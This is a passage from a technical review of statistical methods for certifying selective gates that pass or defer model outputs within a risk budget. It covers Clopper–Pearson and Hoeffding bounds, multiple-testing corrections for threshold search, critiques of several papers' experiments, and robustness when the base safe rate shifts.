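with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 unsafe inputs among 100 it gives 0.207, compared with 0.150 from Clopper–Pearson. With a 20% budget, the same data would fail one test and pass the other.

The margin in Hoeffding's bound depends only on $n$ and $\delta$. It does not shrink for rare events, whose counts vary less than those of common ones, so the bound is especially wasteful for small budgets. Even if none of the passed examples are unsafe, the bound requires $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ of them, so halving the budget $\alpha$ quadruples the number required.

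In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) compare the two minimums for 200 candidate thresholds. They divide $\delta = 0.1$ equally among the thresholds, so each test has a failure probability of 0.0005.

| Budget | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73 | about 380 |
| 5% | 149 | about 1,520 |

With 200 calibration examples, the Hoeffding bound can't certify a 10% risk budget even for a perfect gate. In simulations with 30% of inputs unsafe and a 20% budget, the Clopper–Pearson bound certified 48.1% coverage on average, while the Hoeffding bound certified none.

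Clopper–Pearson needs yes/no labels, but Hoeffding also works when harm varies in size between 0 and 1. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use Hoeffding to bound the average harm of actions an agent takes without a check. In their simulation the true average harm was at most 0.0048, but even with 40,000 calibration records they couldn't certify a budget below 0.014. Zhou and Wang tested a third bound, which tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against a high rate, and it also handles harm of varying size. It certified 43.6% coverage in the simulation where Clopper–Pearson certified 48.1%, so it loses much less coverage than Hoeffding does.

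### The chance of getting a certificate

Having the minimum number of examples doesn't mean that certification is likely. A gate with a true violation rate of 5% is well within a 20% budget, but 11 passed examples contain no unsafe ones only 57% of the time. Priye and colleagues turn this into a planning formula. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of unsafe inputs that still allows certification with $n$ passed examples. If the true violation rate is $r$, then

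$$\Pr(\text{certified}) = \sum_{i=0}^{e^*}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}.$$

The probability of getting a certificate is called *availability*. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = 0.05$. With 179 passed examples, $e^*$ is 11, so at most 11 of them (6.1%) can be unsafe. A gate with a true unsafe rate of 5% meets this limit 81% of the time. An operator who wants at least an 80% chance of a certificate therefore needs 179 passed examples, although 29 would be enough if all of them were safe.

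Many operators want a separate certificate for each group of inputs, such as each tool an agent can call or each category of patient. For all the certificates to hold at once with probability $1-\delta$, the simplest method is to allow each of the $J$ groups a failure probability of $\delta/J$. The table shows how many passed examples each group needs for an 80% chance of certification, with $r$ still at 0.05.

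| Groups | Passed examples per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of labelled examples required per group grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, but every group needs its own examples. If the gate passes 60% of inputs, fifty equally common groups need 37,500 labelled examples in total. The 80% chance of getting a certificate applies to each group separately, so on average 40 of the 50 groups would get one, and the chance that all 50 do is about 1 in 70,000.

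The number of examples needed depends much more on the gap between $r$ and $\alpha$ than on the number of groups. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 passed examples instead of 450. The requirement grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, because the test has to distinguish 9% from 10%. An operator who chooses the loosest threshold whose true rate is within budget makes this gap as small as possible. Some of the coverage calculated in earlier sections therefore can't be achieved with any realistic calibration set.

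The formula also treats $n$, the number of passed examples, as fixed, but it is random. In a small example from Priye and colleagues, using the expected number predicts a certified coverage of 50%, while the exact calculation gives 27.6%.

Low availability also means that an issued certificate can be less reliable than $\delta$ suggests. The failure probability $\delta$ bounds the chance of issuing a wrong certificate across all calibration sets, including those that yield no certificate and so can't produce a wrong one. Balaji (2026) proves in *Certified by Abstention* that if a procedure issues a certificate with probability $P$, the share of issued certificates that are wrong can be as high as $\delta/P$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.8$, that is 12.5%. With the same $\delta$ and $P$ at 0.1 or less, every issued certificate could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

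Balaji simulated a case close to this extreme, with 78 calibration examples, 22% of them unsafe on average, and an 11% budget. The procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of the simulated calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The overruns were small, with violation rates typically exceeding the budget by 4% to 12% of its value. An operator can guard against wrong certificates by estimating availability before calibration and distrusting a certificate that was unlikely to appear.

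### What merging groups gains and hides

If a group has too few examples, the operator can merge it with others. The merged group has more passed examples, and fewer certificates share $\delta$. Merging fifty groups into five makes each group ten times the size and lowers the number of examples each one needs from 450 to 287.

A certificate for merged groups covers only their average violation rate. Suppose one group has 900 passed inputs with a true violation rate of 5%, and another has 100 with a rate of 30%. The merged rate is 7.5%, so a certificate for a 10% budget is correct, yet the smaller group's violation rate is three times the budget. Priye and colleagues warn against merging groups that a deployment must keep distinct, such as legally defined ones, unless the operator has specified in advance which merges are allowed.

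In a test on requests to a conversational assistant, sorted into 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios lowered certified coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of groups. With this restriction, about six of the 18 scenarios still had no certified group on average.

Merging groups doesn't always raise coverage, because separate groups can have separate thresholds. For a recommendation system with a 20% risk budget, coverage rose from 65% with one group to 79% with two. Beyond some number of groups, the shortage of examples in each group outweighs this benefit.

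Estimation error makes it hard to choose the best merges. In simulations, a planner given every group's true traffic and violation rate certified 15.7 points more coverage than balancing the groups' sizes did. A planner given estimates gained only 0.5 points, because it tended to pick merges that looked good by chance. Proposing merges on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another raised the gain to 6.0 points, but merging groups in random order, with balanced sizes, did nearly as well.

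Priye and colleagues also tried giving a larger share of $\delta$ to groups that are close to certification. This keeps the overall guarantee as long as the operator fixes the shares before calibration and they add up to at most $\delta$. The change raised coverage by 3.8 points on average with true rates and by 1.1 points with estimates.

### A threshold search that breaks the guarantee

The calculations so far cover a single test per group, at a threshold chosen in advance. Operators usually want to search for the loosest threshold that passes, but each extra test adds another chance of passing a bad threshold by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that with $N$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass can reach $1-(1-\delta)^N$, which is 99.5% for 50 tests at $\delta = 0.1$. For a gate, this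 chance grows more slowly with the number of tests, because tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data.

Uddin and colleagues treat every distinct score in the calibration set as a candidate threshold. Their algorithm starts at the lowest one, which passes every input, and moves up until the Clopper–Pearson bound is within budget. Each test uses the full $\delta$. They argue that no correction is needed because this is *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests hypotheses in an order set beforehand. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues past failures. The algorithm therefore gives the same result as testing every threshold and picking the lowest one whose bound is within budget.

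A useless gate shows the harm. Suppose its scores are random and the true violation rate is just above 20% at every threshold, so any certificate for a 20% budget is wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, consider just two of the tests in the search:

- The top 18 inputs pass if at most 1 is unsafe, which has a probability of 9.9%.
- The top 11 inputs pass if none is unsafe, which has a probability of 8.6%.

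The two tests pass 9.9% and 8.6% of the time, so each is within the 10% limit. Both pass together 5.0% of the time, so at least one passes $9.9 + 8.6 - 5.0 = 13.5\%$ of the time. Adding a third test, in which the top 25 pass if at most 2 are unsafe, raises this to 16.7%. The algorithm would run all of these tests and many others, so its failure probability for this gate is higher than the guaranteed 10%. The guarantee that Uddin and colleagues state for any gate and any distribution is therefore false.

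Wrongful certification is most likely when the true rate is just over the budget. If the useless gate's true rate is 25%, the first two tests wrongly certify it only 6.3% of the time, though the full search would do so more often. A better gate doesn't remove the problem, because the search tests thresholds slightly over budget before it reaches the good ones, and it stops at the first that passes, even by chance. Uddin and colleagues present their method as simpler than others with the same kind of guarantee, but it is simpler because it omits the correction for multiple tests.

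Taking thresholds from the calibration scores causes a smaller problem, because the input whose score sets the threshold isn't a random draw from the inputs that pass. Balaji leaves that input out and counts only those that score strictly higher. Including it, as Uddin and colleagues do, is safe if inputs exactly at the threshold are at least as likely to be unsafe as the average input that passes. This is plausible for a gate that ranks well, but not guaranteed.

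### Start strict and stop at the first failure

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general framework for this kind of search. For each candidate threshold, the operator tests the hypothesis that its violation rate exceeds $\alpha$, and the threshold passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. The operator can use any testing method that keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below $\delta$, and can then choose any threshold that passes, such as the one with the largest coverage.

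Fixed-sequence testing is one such method. The operator tests a strict threshold first, loosens it in steps fixed in advance, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a short proof that every test can use the full $\delta$. The procedure can return a threshold that is truly over budget only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The proof doesn't require the violation rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

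For the useless gate, a sequence that starts with the top 11 inputs produces a wrong certificate only if those 11 are all safe. The probability of this is 8.6%, however many looser thresholds are tested afterwards. Uddin and colleagues could also have kept their loosest-first order and stopped at the first failure, but the search would usually have ended at once. Their first test is whether passing every input stays within the risk budget, and a gate is needed only when it doesn't.

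A sequence can also start at too strict a threshold. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes an earlier version of its method that certified none of 45 combinations of data split and budget. In 15 of 18 runs, nothing passed at the first threshold, so the upper bound there was 100% and the search ended. In Balaji's setting, a sequence whose first threshold passes nine examples can't certify a budget below 23%, because the bound is too high even if all nine are safe.

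The minimum sample sizes give a sensible starting threshold. Balaji's procedure takes all its thresholds from training data and starts with one that should pass about as many examples as the budget requires. It accepts or rejects language models' worked solutions to mathematics problems, with a budget set at three quarters of each model's overall error rate. Average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% when every threshold received an equal share of $\delta$.

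If the operator doesn't know where to start, they can run several sequences of tests from different starting points and split $\delta$ equally among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 starting points when neighbouring tests are highly correlated. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the same method for language models that may decline to answer.

### Sharing δ among the thresholds

The *Bonferroni correction* allows each of $N$ thresholds a failure probability of $\delta/N$. The chance that any of them passes wrongly is then at most $\delta$, and the operator can test them in any order. The table shows how this changes the minimum number of passed examples when none is unsafe and $\delta = 0.1$.

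| Budget | 1 threshold | 20 thresholds | 300 thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11 | 24 | 36 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 | 76 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 | 157 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 | 797 |

The loss is larger than these minimums suggest, because real gates also pass some unsafe inputs. With a 20% budget and a threshold that passes 72 of 300 calibration examples, a single test with the full $\delta$ allows up to 9 unsafe inputs among the 72. Sharing $\delta$ among 20 thresholds lowers that limit to 5, and sharing it among 300 lowers the limit to 3. If Uddin and colleagues corrected their search in this way, they could still certify a 20% budget where most passed inputs are safe. But with 300 calibration examples, they could not certify a 5% budget for any gate that passes less than about half of the inputs.

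The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds pass mostly the same inputs and therefore tend to succeed or fail together. Testing fewer thresholds reduces this excess strictness. Gurram uses 15 per group and reports that a much finer grid cut certified coverage from 0.55% to 0.09%. He also splits $\delta$ equally between a refined version of the Bonferroni correction and a fixed sequence. This combination was the only variant that did not collapse on any of his three document collections.

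Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and then moves to the stricter or looser half depending on the result. With 5,000 calibration examples the search takes 13 tests, so each test is allowed an error probability of $\delta/13$. Their proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although each one depends on earlier results. This gap is harmless if $V$ never falls as the threshold loosens, because a search that wrongly rejects a good threshold moves to stricter ones, which are also good. The first wrong certificate can therefore occur only at one of 13 thresholds that the true violation rates determine in advance. If $V$ can fall as the threshold loosens, as with a dented ROC curve, dividing $\delta$ by 13 may not be enough.

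### A bound for every threshold at once

A *simultaneous bound* holds at every threshold at once with probability $1-\delta$, so the operator can see all the bounds before picking any threshold whose bound is within budget. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gets such bounds for image classifiers by applying Clopper–Pearson with a shared $\delta$ to a finite list of thresholds, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

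For a single budget, this is the same as the Bonferroni correction and needs the same sample sizes. But the bounds don't depend on $\alpha$, so the operator can compare several budgets, or change the budget after seeing the results, without using more of $\delta$. A fixed sequence tests one budget, and testing another would need a further share of $\delta$.

An operator can also bound the violation rate at every possible threshold, without using a list. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound and found that it performed poorly in practice. They had expected this, because the bound has to hold at every threshold, while the operator needs only one good threshold.

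## What have experiments found?

Zhou and Wang ran the cleanest test of how much the base safe rate matters, a simulation that varied the rate without changing how well the score separates safe from unsafe inputs. Safe and unsafe scores followed normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.86. In each run, they drew 200 calibration examples and used the Clopper–Pearson bound to find the loosest threshold they could certify, dividing $\delta = 0.1$ equally among 200 candidate thresholds. They then measured coverage on 5,000 new inputs and averaged it over 100 runs. The table shows the results for a 20% risk budget. We calculated the third column from the two distributions.

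| Base safe rate | $C$ | Largest coverage within budget | Certified coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 100% | 98.7% |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 83% | 48.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 45% | 4.3% |

The base safe rate explains the fall in the third column, and the small calibration set explains most of the remaining loss. With $\delta$ shared among 200 thresholds, a certificate requires at least 35 passed examples, all of which must be safe. At a base safe rate of 0.5, a threshold that passes 35 of the 200 examples on average has a true violation rate of about 7%, so all 35 would be safe only about 7% of the time. Looser thresholds pass more examples, but a larger share of those are unsafe.

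Tighter budgets worsen the shortage of data. With 90% of inputs safe and a 5% budget, the score could cover 86% of inputs, but the average certified coverage was 0.8%. A certificate at this budget needs 149 passed examples with none unsafe, which is three quarters of the calibration set.

### Thresholds without a certificate

Zhou and Wang also tested the common shortcut of taking the loosest threshold whose observed unsafe rate on the calibration set is within budget, with no margin for sampling error. The table shows how often the violation rate on the 5,000 new inputs exceeded the budget.

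| Base safe rate | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 58% | 54% |

A rule that aims exactly at the budget should exceed it about half the time, and more often if it picks the loosest of many thresholds that look acceptable. The shortcut is harmless in the top right cell because passing every input there is already well within budget.

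The risk at certified thresholds never exceeded the budget in 2,700 simulated runs, although $\delta$ allowed this in 10% of them. In many runs the gate passed nothing, so the risk couldn't exceed the budget. The Bonferroni correction also makes the tests stricter than necessary.

The same team then tested real detectors, splitting each dataset at random into calibration and test halves 50 times. One detector identifies AI-generated images and has an AUC of 0.835. Of its 1,500 images, 700 are fakes, and an unsafe input is a fake that the detector accepts as real. With Clopper–Pearson, certified coverage was 10.3% at a 20% risk budget and 72.0% at a 40% budget. The other detectors detect machine faults from sound, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.65, and half of their recordings contain a fault. Their certified coverage was zero or close to zero at budgets of 20% or less.

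Without a certificate, the image detector covered 47.2% of inputs at a 20% budget and exceeded the budget in 44% of splits. One of the sound detectors covered only 3.3% and exceeded the budget in 68% of splits. But 3.3% of the 700 test recordings is about 23, and a threshold with a true violation rate of exactly 20% would have a measured rate above 20% in half of test sets that small. For the sound detectors, the number of splits over budget is therefore a poor measure of how far the true rates exceeded it.

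### The 35-dataset study

Uddin and colleagues tested a gate in the strict sense, one that uses only the input. They split the 2,000 configurations in each of their 35 datasets into 1,100 for training and 300 each for validation, calibration and testing. For each dataset they tried six tolerances and ten budgets from 5% to 80%, with $\delta = 0.1$. They compared the gate with a fixed threshold of 0.5, an oracle given the set of safe inputs, a random choice of inputs at the same coverage, and a regression method described below.

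The next table shows results for a 20% budget. We calculated the number of datasets with coverage and their average coverage. The significance tests show that 14, 23 and 28 datasets had any coverage at the three loosest tolerances. There were 66 cases with coverage in total, which leaves one for $\tau = 0$.

| $\tau$ | Average $\pi$ | Median AUC | Average coverage | Datasets with coverage | Their average coverage | Their average $V$ |
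| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| −1.0 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.3% | 1 | about 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 24.3% | 14 | 61% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 23 | 68% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 66.1% | 28 | 83% | 12% |

Coverage rises with $\pi$, and the gates with the highest AUCs pass no inputs. This agrees with the simulation, though this test isolates the effect of $\pi$ less well because changing the tolerance changes both $\pi$ and what the gate has to learn.

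Replacing the forest with another fallback model made little difference. At $\tau = 1$, average coverage was 41.9% with XGBoost, another ensemble of trees, and 47.1% with a neural network. These runs used the same 35 datasets, so they add no evidence about other kinds of data.

For $\tau = -1.5$, the formula $1 - 1/(2C)$ gives an AUC condition of 0.98, but the paper's table has 0.92. Averaging the condition over datasets can't explain the difference. A stricter tolerance never raises a dataset's $\pi$, so the average condition at $\tau = -1.5$ can't be lower than the 0.95 printed for $\tau = -1$. The paper also gives two average violation rates for $\tau = 0.5$, 15% and 5.9%. The 5.9% figure counts the 21 datasets with no coverage as zero.

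### Did steep ROC curves let weak gates succeed?

At $\tau = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, coverage was substantial although the median AUC was below the level that guarantees it. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to steep local sections of the ROC curve, which would let a weak gate pick out a small, very safe group. But the group was not small at $\tau = 0.5$, where the gates that passed anything passed 61% of inputs on average.

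The fixed-threshold baseline helps to show how much those gates reduced violations. On the 14 datasets with coverage, the baseline's violation rate was about 22%, 7.6 points higher than the gate's. Unless the gates ranked worse than chance, passing every input would have produced a violation rate at least as high as the baseline's, so on average at most about 78% of inputs in these datasets were safe. The true share was probably not much lower, because logistic regression gives most inputs a score above 0.5 when most of them are safe.

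With no gate, these datasets therefore came close to a 20% budget but on average slightly exceeded it. Getting from 22% unsafe to 15% at 61% coverage takes a TPR of about 67% and an FPR of about 40%, a ratio of only 1.7. A concave ROC curve with an AUC of 0.63 can reach that point, so gates a little better than the median would be enough, even if their curves had no steep section.

A second experiment shows the problem with the slope explanation more clearly. Uddin and colleagues repeated the study on 22 general-purpose datasets, on subjects such as air quality, house prices, bicycle hire and robotics, and found that the gates ranked inputs barely better than chance.

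| $\tau$ | Average $\pi$ | Median AUC | Average coverage | Average $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.0 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0 | – |
| 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 45.2% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 46.2% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 55.7% | 4% |

With $\pi = 0.69$ and an AUC of 0.52, a concave gate can cover at most about 8% of inputs at a 20% budget, according to the upper bound derived earlier. The reported average coverage is almost six times that.

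The averages make sense if the datasets differ widely in their share of safe inputs. Suppose that at $\tau = 0.5$ ten datasets have 95% safe inputs and the other twelve have about 47%. The average $\pi$ is then 0.69. If the procedure passes everything on the first ten and nothing on the rest, average coverage is 45% and the violation rate on the ten is 5%. These match the reported figures, even though the gate does not separate safe from unsafe inputs within any dataset.

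Other numbers in the replication are consistent with this. At a 20% budget, 38 combinations of dataset and tolerance had nonzero coverage. If the printed coverages are averages over all 22 datasets, the gate must have passed about 88% of inputs on average in those 38 combinations. According to the caption, the averages include only datasets with coverage, but that can't be right for the rows that show zero coverage. Even if it were right for the other rows, a gate with a concave ROC curve and an AUC of 0.52 can pass 45% of inputs at a 5% violation rate only if at least 94.5% of all inputs are safe.

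The budget also had less effect than in the main study. Tightening it from 30% to 10% cut the number of cases with coverage from 43 to 35, whereas in the main study the number fell from 82 to 34. This would happen if nearly every input in the datasets were safe, because a 10% budget would then be almost as easy to meet as a 30% one.

The datasets may differ so much because their targets are in different units. The tolerance is in the units of whatever the model predicts, so an extra error of 0.5 is enormous for a quantity between 0 and 1 and trivial for a count in the hundreds. Unless someone rescaled the targets first, a tolerance of 0.5 makes nearly every input safe on some datasets and hardly matters on others. The average $\pi$ rises only from 0.18 to 0.19 between $\tau = -1.5$ and $-1$, then jumps to 0.69 at $\tau = 0.5$, as it would if many datasets never had a degradation larger than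 half a unit.

None of this completely rules out the slope explanation, because with a median AUC of 0.52, up to half of the datasets could have much better gates. If a dataset with $\pi = 0.69$ passed 45% of its inputs at a 5% violation rate, its gate would need an AUC of at least 0.77, assuming a concave ROC curve. Ten such datasets could be above the median. However, their gates would be succeeding by ranking inputs well, which differs from a weak gate succeeding because its curve has a steep corner.

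Reporting $\pi$, the AUC and the coverage for each dataset at each tolerance would settle whether Uddin and colleagues' explanation is right. Results from the random baseline would be almost as useful. A random choice of inputs has an expected violation rate of $1-\pi$, so if the baseline's rate stays within 20% wherever the gate has coverage, the gate wasn't needed there. If the baseline is far over budget and the gate passes a small group of inputs that are nearly all safe, their explanation is right. Uddin and colleagues ran this baseline, but their tables don't include its results. Based on the figures they do report, differences between datasets are the likelier explanation.

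### Why the regression baseline failed

An operator could predict an input's degradation $d$, instead of whether the input is safe, and pass the input if the prediction is low enough. Uddin and colleagues fitted a linear model to $d$ and used the calibration set to find a margin to add to its predictions. For a 20% budget, the prediction plus the margin is at least the true $d$ on 80% of inputs. An input passes if this sum is at most $\tau$.

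The regression method exceeded the 20% budget in 57 of the 102 cases where it passed any inputs, compared with 8 of 66 for the gate. At $\tau = 1$ it also covered fewer inputs than the gate, 32.0% against 44.6%. But at $\tau = 0.5$ it covered more than the gate on 11 datasets and less on 10.

The 80% guarantee covers all inputs, but the budget applies only to those that pass. At most 20% of all inputs can be unsafe and still pass, because an unsafe input passes only if its upper limit is too low. If the method passes 32% of inputs, unsafe ones could make up 20 of those 32 percentage points, a violation rate of 62.5%, without breaking the guarantee. Selecting inputs with low predictions makes a high violation rate more likely, because it favours inputs whose degradation the model underestimates.

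A more flexible regression model, gradient boosting, exceeded the budget in 128 of 177 cases (72%). Uddin and colleagues say that it passes inputs more aggressively because it is more accurate, but they give no prediction errors to show that it is more accurate. The two percentages also describe different sets of cases. Boosting passed inputs in 75 more cases, some of which were probably at strict tolerances where most inputs are unsafe.

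They conclude that classification suits routing better than regression does. Their comparison can't show this, because the two methods differ in both what they predict and how they set the threshold. A fairer test would use the regression model's predicted degradation as the gate's score and choose the threshold with the same Clopper–Pearson procedure. Regression might well rank the inputs as accurately as classification does.

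### More overruns than δ seems to allow

At strict budgets, the gate exceeded its budget in more than 10% of cases, the maximum a reader might expect with $\delta = 0.1$.

| Budget | Cases with coverage | Over budget on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | not stated | 36% |
| 10% | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| 20% | 66 | 8 (12%) |
| 30% | 82 | 6 (7%) |
| 50% | 112 | 8 (7%) |

Uddin and colleagues attribute overruns at strict budgets to small samples. The threshold is high at these budgets, so few calibration examples pass and the upper bound on risk is "correct but necessarily loose". However, a loose upper bound overestimates the risk, so it rules out good thresholds and can't let bad ones through. Looseness alone would therefore reduce overruns.

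Their other suggestion, that the count includes only cases with coverage, is sound. The 7 overruns at a 10% budget are 3.3% of all 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance. Since $\delta$ limits wrong certificates as a share of all calibration sets, an overrun rate of 21% among the cases with coverage doesn't contradict the guarantee. The 3.3% doesn't confirm the guarantee either, because it includes 70 cases where the tolerance was negative and the gate had almost no chance of passing anything. Averaging over such cases can hide a dataset whose own failure probability is well above 10%.

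Noise in the test set also creates apparent overruns. Suppose a threshold only just passes the calibration test, so that its observed rate is about 1.28 standard errors below the budget. A test set with the same number of passed inputs has a standard error of its own, and the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The test rate then exceeds the budget about 18% of the time, because $1.28/\sqrt{2}$ is only 0.91. If the cases were independent, 7 or more overruns in 34 would have a probability of 5% at a rate of 10%, and of 41% at a rate of 18%. (They aren't fully independent, since the same dataset appears at several tolerances.)

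The noise can be even larger at a 5% budget. If a threshold passes 45 test inputs and at least 3 of them are unsafe, its measured violation rate is over budget. This happens 27% of the time when the true violation rate is 4%, which is within budget.

The uncorrected threshold search described earlier adds real overruns to the apparent ones. It probably adds more of them at strict budgets, where it tries many thresholds before one passes. The printed results aren't enough to distinguish this effect from noise. Zhou and Wang had no overruns with a corrected search, but they also had far more test inputs. Repeating the 35-dataset study over many random splits, with and without the correction, would show how much of the excess comes from the uncorrected search.

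The overrun rate also varied with the fallback model. At a 10% budget it was 21% with the forest, 14% with XGBoost and 10% with the neural network, while at a 20% budget the neural network had the highest rate, 16.5%. The 22-dataset replication had no overruns in 35 cases at a 10% budget and one in 38 at 20%. Datasets like these, with violation rates of around 5%, have plenty of room under either budget. Uddin and colleagues instead credit the replication's weak gates, which they say force the procedure to use strict thresholds and pass fewer inputs, but coverage at $\tau = 0.5$ was higher in the replication, 45% against 24%.

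### Tool calls, moderation, skin lesions and recommendations

Priye and colleagues applied one certification method to four tasks. In the first, a language model with 14 billion parameters chooses a function and its arguments, and the system either executes the call or defers it. In the second, a classifier has flagged comments as toxic, and the system decides which ones to block automatically. The third task is to classify images of skin lesions, and the fourth is to recommend films that a user will rate at least four. These systems aren't gates in the strict sense, because their scores use the models' own confidence.

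The table shows average certified coverage with a single threshold for all inputs and $\delta = 0.1$. We computed $C$ from the success rates.

| Task | Success rate | $C$ at 10% | 30% budget | 20% budget | 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin lesions | 0.86 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Tool calls | 0.83 | 1.8 | 100% | 79% | 17% |
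| Recommendation | 0.76 | 2.8 | 100% | 65% | 32% |

All four tasks meet a 30% budget without rejecting anything, as their success rates imply. At 10%, the two tasks with the lowest $C$ keep the most coverage, but recommendation does better than tool calls despite its lower success rate. Recommendation may have a better ranking, and it had more data, with 8,000 records against 753 for tool calls.

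The shortage of data probably also explains the tool-call result at the 20% risk budget. Since 83% of calls were correct, the error rate was 17%, which meets the budget without a threshold. But certifying a margin of three percentage points with an 80% chance of success takes roughly 760 records, and only 753 were available for both certification and testing.

The moderation result looks better than it would in practice. Priye and colleagues kept all the toxic comments and only a sample of the rest, which made 48% of their pool toxic. If 10% of comments were toxic and the classifier kept its TPR and FPR, only about half of the comments it flagged would be toxic, and $C$ at a 10% budget would be about 9. Each task used only one trained model, so the averages over ten random splits don't show how much the results would change with another model.

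### Product search at budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%

Online shops often lack details such as a product's colour or pattern. In *CVE-SAI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model to infer these from the product photo. Their system decides whether to add each value to the search index, where a mistake would affect every later search. A value is unsafe if it is wrong or the photo doesn't support it. This system, too, decides after the model has answered.

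Its admission rule combines several checks. One blurs the part of the photo that seems to support the answer and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Another blurs everything else and tests whether the answer stays the same. With a 5% budget and $\delta = 0.05$ shared among 324 candidate rules, the chosen rule admitted 1,184 calibration values, of which 32 (2.7%) were unsafe, and the upper bound on the unsafe share was 4.83%. On new products it admitted 1,652 of 3,712 values (44.5% coverage), of which 39 (2.4%) were unsafe. A threshold with no certificate covered 50.0%, but 5.8% of the values it admitted were unsafe.

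Sun and colleagues also removed checks one at a time and recalibrated. The inferred values and the share of them that were safe stayed the same, so this experiment tested the effect of the gate's ranking, unlike the simulation that varied only the base safe rate. Coverage was 44.5% with the full set of checks, 31.8% with only the first blurring check for visual evidence, and 33.6% with only the second. The better ranking raised coverage by about a third or more with the budget and the base safe rate fixed.

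Changing the budget had a larger effect. Coverage was 31.25% with a 1% budget, 44.5% with 5% and 64.0% with 10%. The 1% result is hard to reconcile with the method. If $\delta$ and the number of rules stayed the same, a 1% budget requires at least 874 admitted calibration values if none are unsafe, and about 1,125 if one is. There were about 2,784 calibration values, and 31.25% of those is 870. Calibration coverage can differ a little from test coverage, so the result is possible, but only if the rule admitted slightly more than 870 calibration values and none were unsafe.

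## Does the guarantee survive a change of inputs, and does it hold for every group?

A certificate holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration set. Once the gate is in use, the share of safe inputs may fall. Suppose the safe inputs still resemble the old safe ones and the unsafe inputs the old unsafe ones, so TPR and FPR at the chosen threshold stay the same. For a gate with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%, a ratio of 5, Bayes' rule gives

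$$V = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi) + 5\pi}.$$

At $\pi = 0.66$ the violation rate is 9%, less than half of a 20% budget. At $\pi = 0.40$ it is 23%, which is over budget, even though the gate separates safe from unsafe inputs exactly as well as before.

To find the breaking point, write $R$ for TPR/FPR at the threshold in use, set $R$ equal to the required ratio $C$, and solve for $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\alpha R}.$$

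With $R = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ this is 0.44. The table gives the lowest base safe rate that other gates can tolerate.

| TPR/FPR | 20% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

An operator who picks the loosest threshold within budget leaves no room for the base safe rate to fall, because $R = C$ at that threshold and $\pi_{\min}$ equals the current rate. In practice the certificate leaves a little room, because the upper bound on $V$ must also be within budget. A gate whose true violation rate is 14% at $\pi = 0.66$ goes over a 20% budget when $\pi$ falls to 0.56. A larger calibration set shrinks this margin, because it lets the operator certify a looser threshold.

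The operator can leave a margin for a fall in $\pi$, the share of safe inputs, by certifying the gate to a stricter budget than it needs to keep in use. To stay within 20% even if $\pi$ falls from 0.66 to 0.40, the gate has to meet a budget of 7.9% at calibration.

### What would monitoring notice?

If TPR and FPR really are fixed, the operator can detect the fall without any labels, because coverage falls too:

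$$c = \mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

For the gate above, coverage is 36.4% at $\pi = 0.66$ and 27.8% at the breaking point. This drop of 8.6 percentage points is easy to detect with 1,000 inputs, because chance moves the share that passes by about 1.4 points. A stricter gate with the same ratio of TPR to FPR, such as a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 1%, is harder to monitor. Its coverage falls from 3.6% to 2.8%, and the operator would need roughly ten times as many inputs to detect the drop as reliably.

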